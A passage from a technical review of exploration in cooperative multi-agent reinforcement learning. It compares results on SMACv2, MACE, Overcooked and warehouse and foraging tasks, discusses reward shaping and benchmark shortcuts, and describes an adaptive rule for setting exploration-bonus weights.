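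A battle like this is easier for independent learners than it looks. All agents know the time step, so they can use it to coordinate, as in the methods that rely on rules agreed in advance, and each has to learn only its own sequence of actions. The same is true of the grid puzzles if the agents start in fixed positions, because the doors and moves involve no chance. These tests are therefore weaker evidence about acting under uncertainty. This matters less for exploration, where the hard part is finding a successful sequence for the first time.

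SMACv2 removes the shortcut by drawing each team's unit types at random for every battle, randomising the starting positions and giving each type its real sight and attack range, with a minimum attack range of 2. Blind agents learned no good policy on any of its maps. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, which suggests that MAPPO gained little from seeing the full state. QMIX generally did better than both. Agents won about half their battles when the sides had equal numbers and very few when the enemy had extra units. These results come from three runs per map.

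Ellis and colleagues also built a harder version in which hidden information matters. Only the first agent to see an enemy is sure to keep seeing it for the rest of the battle. The others may never see it, even at close range, and have to work out where to aim from the first agent's behaviour. Teams of six against five enemies came close to solving some of these tasks when every agent could see every enemy, but struggled when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it.

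None of these changes makes the reward sparser. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect from their results that random starts may even make exploration easier. SMACv2 therefore tests whether agents can adapt to new situations, while the MACE battles test whether they can find a first win.

### Methods from StarCraft on other tasks

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 methods on tasks without an opponent. Four of them add an exploration incentive:

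- **MASER** sets intermediate goals.
- **EMC** rewards errors in predicting the agents' own value estimates.
- **EOI** rewards agents for behaving in recognisably different ways.
- **CDS** also encourages differences between agents, while letting them share useful experience.

EOI had done well on a football game, and the other three on SMAC.

The tasks include level-based foraging, where several agents must stand next to a piece of food and collect it together. They also include a warehouse where robots earn a reward only for delivering shelves. In Pressure Plate, agents stand on plates to open doors for the others. MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, also has a central value function.

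| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | MASER | EMC | EOI | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8 by 8 grid | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30 by 30 grid | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | 27.4 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −282 | −136 | −211 | −88 | −4,518 | −3,051 | −1,926 |

A foraging score of 1 means that the agents collected everything. The exploration methods often did worst on tasks with sparse rewards, where they should help most, though CDS was a partial exception, with some of the best scores in the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failures of MASER and EMC to their reliance on value estimates. When agents almost never earn a reward, these estimates contain no information about the task, so the goals and bonuses based on them are arbitrary. MASER's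 failure on the grid puzzles fits this explanation.

The researchers kept the settings that the original papers recommend for hard tasks. This puts methods with sensitive bonus weights at a disadvantage, although preliminary tests showed no significant differences between settings. Some exploration methods were also slow to train. EMC took 19 days on average in the warehouse, while MAPPO took 12 hours.

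In Pressure Plate, each agent receives a reward at every step that rises as it gets closer to its own plate. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the reward this way but list it as sparse. The reward guides agents to the positions they have to hold, which agents in Pass have to discover for themselves. Success on Pressure Plate is therefore little evidence that a method could solve Pass, even though the two tasks look similar.

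All 11 methods use centralised training, and all except HAPPO shared policy parameters between agents on nearly all tasks. The study includes neither independent learners nor MACE, so its results apply only indirectly to independent learning. They show that good results on SMAC don't guarantee good exploration elsewhere.

*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) reports progress on several tasks listed as open challenges in the benchmark, which Kontogiannis also worked on. Each agent learns to reconstruct the useful parts of its teammates' observations from its own, and earns a bonus when its resulting belief about the hidden state is new. The method outperformed leading alternatives in foraging, the warehouse and a navigation task. Independent learners can't use it because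 agents need their teammates' observations during training, though not when acting.

### Overcooked scores under different rewards

Designers can make Overcooked easier by shaping the reward, which means adding points for intermediate steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues rewarded only deliveries, although their software can also reward each completed part of an order. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on the same kitchens by self-play, in which a policy practises with copies of itself.

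| Kitchen | MAA2C, deliveries only | MAPPO, deliveries only | PPO in self-play (Gessler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 259 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 488 | 0.3 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.1 | 0.07 | 214 |

Both methods learned in Cramped Room. Either cook can do every step alone there, which makes a first delivery by chance more likely. In Asymmetric Advantages, two closely related methods ended at opposite extremes. In Coordination Ring, none of the 11 methods learned to cook in 100 million steps. The best averaged 0.13 points per episode, or about one soup every 150 episodes.

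PPO's score of 214 means its agents delivered more than ten soups per episode in that kitchen, so such a learner can do the task. But differences in the software, networks, training and possibly the reward could contribute to the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of shaping. A direct test would train the same agents twice, changing only the reward setting.

Some of the deliveries-only scores also look like averages of fewer than the five runs that Papadopoulos and colleagues state. QMIX scored 300 ± 300 in Asymmetric Advantages, which is what two runs scoring 600 and 0 would give. QPLEX, a related method, scored 86.67 ± 122.57 in Cramped Room, which matches three runs scoring 260, 0 and 0. A difference between two such averages may depend on a single lucky run.

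Gessler and colleagues criticise the original game for a different reason. Their PPO agents often failed when paired with partners from other training runs. The score fell from 214 to 96 in the Coordination Ring kitchen and from 163 to 59 in Counter Circuit. They then started training episodes from situations that had occurred when agents from different runs played together. Agents still practised only with copies of themselves, but they now scored 198 and 140 respectively with unfamiliar partners.

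Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly failed because they had seen too few situations, and that the game involves little real disagreement about how to coordinate. The extra starting situations also raised scores with familiar partners, from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 184 in Counter Circuit, so ordinary PPO had left useful parts of the kitchen unexplored even after learning to cook.

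OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, limits how far each cook can see, randomises the recipe and can randomise the starting positions. In some kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe is wanted and must signal it to the other. Agents that trained together invented private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. In one such kitchen, they scored 145 with their training partner but −81 with a partner from another training run. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training on a wider range of situations did not close this gap.

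In all the MACE experiments, agents played with the teammates they had trained with, so the scores don't show whether separately trained agents, such as robots from different firms, could work together.

### One battle under four sets of rules

Several papers report results for three marines against three, but each sets up the battle differently.

| Experiment | Reward | Method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
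| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Damage, kills and winning | IPPO, shared networks | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 200 for winning, 10 per kill | IPPO with local novelty, separate networks | About 37.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Outcome only | QMIX | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Outcome only | CMAE | 48% |
| Nimonkar and colleagues | 1 for winning | IPPO | 0% |
| Nimonkar and colleagues | 1 for winning | MAPPO | 36% |

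The last two results come from SMAX, where contrastive learning did far better but learned from a goal instead of a reward. The same method can win every battle or none depending on the reward, so results are comparable only within one experiment. It is unknown how much better MACE does than CMAE or contrastive learning in this battle.

### Bonus weights and larger teams

The weight of the exploration bonus is another obstacle to comparing results. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that small changes in this weight can make training fail completely, and that the best value differs from task to task. They set the weight automatically:

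$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,\sigma\left(\kappa\,(R_{\text{target}} - \bar R)\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is a running average of the team's return, $R_{\text{target}}$ is a return within the achievable range, $\kappa$ sets how quickly the weight changes, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. If $\kappa R_{\text{target}} = 4$, a team that has never earned a reward explores at 98% of the way from the minimum to the maximum weight. When its average return reaches the target, the weight is halfway between them.

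Independent learners could use this rule without exchanging information, since they all receive the same reward. The designer still has to know roughly what return is achievable.

A second rule gives each agent its own multiplier, based on how steady its novelty signal is. An agent whose novelty depends on what its teammates do receives a noisier signal and explores less. This protects coordination the team has already learned, but it may be the wrong rule for Pass, where everything an agent discovers behind the door depends on its partner holding the switch. The rule could therefore weaken the bonus that draws the agent through the door.

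Oh and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with ten runs each, including SMAX battles with teams of 8 and 27, and it had or tied for the highest return on all seven. Training collapsed when they replaced their distance-based novelty measure with visit counts or RND. MACE uses those two measures, but in teams of at most eight, and its designers chose the weights by hand for each group of tasks or each battle.
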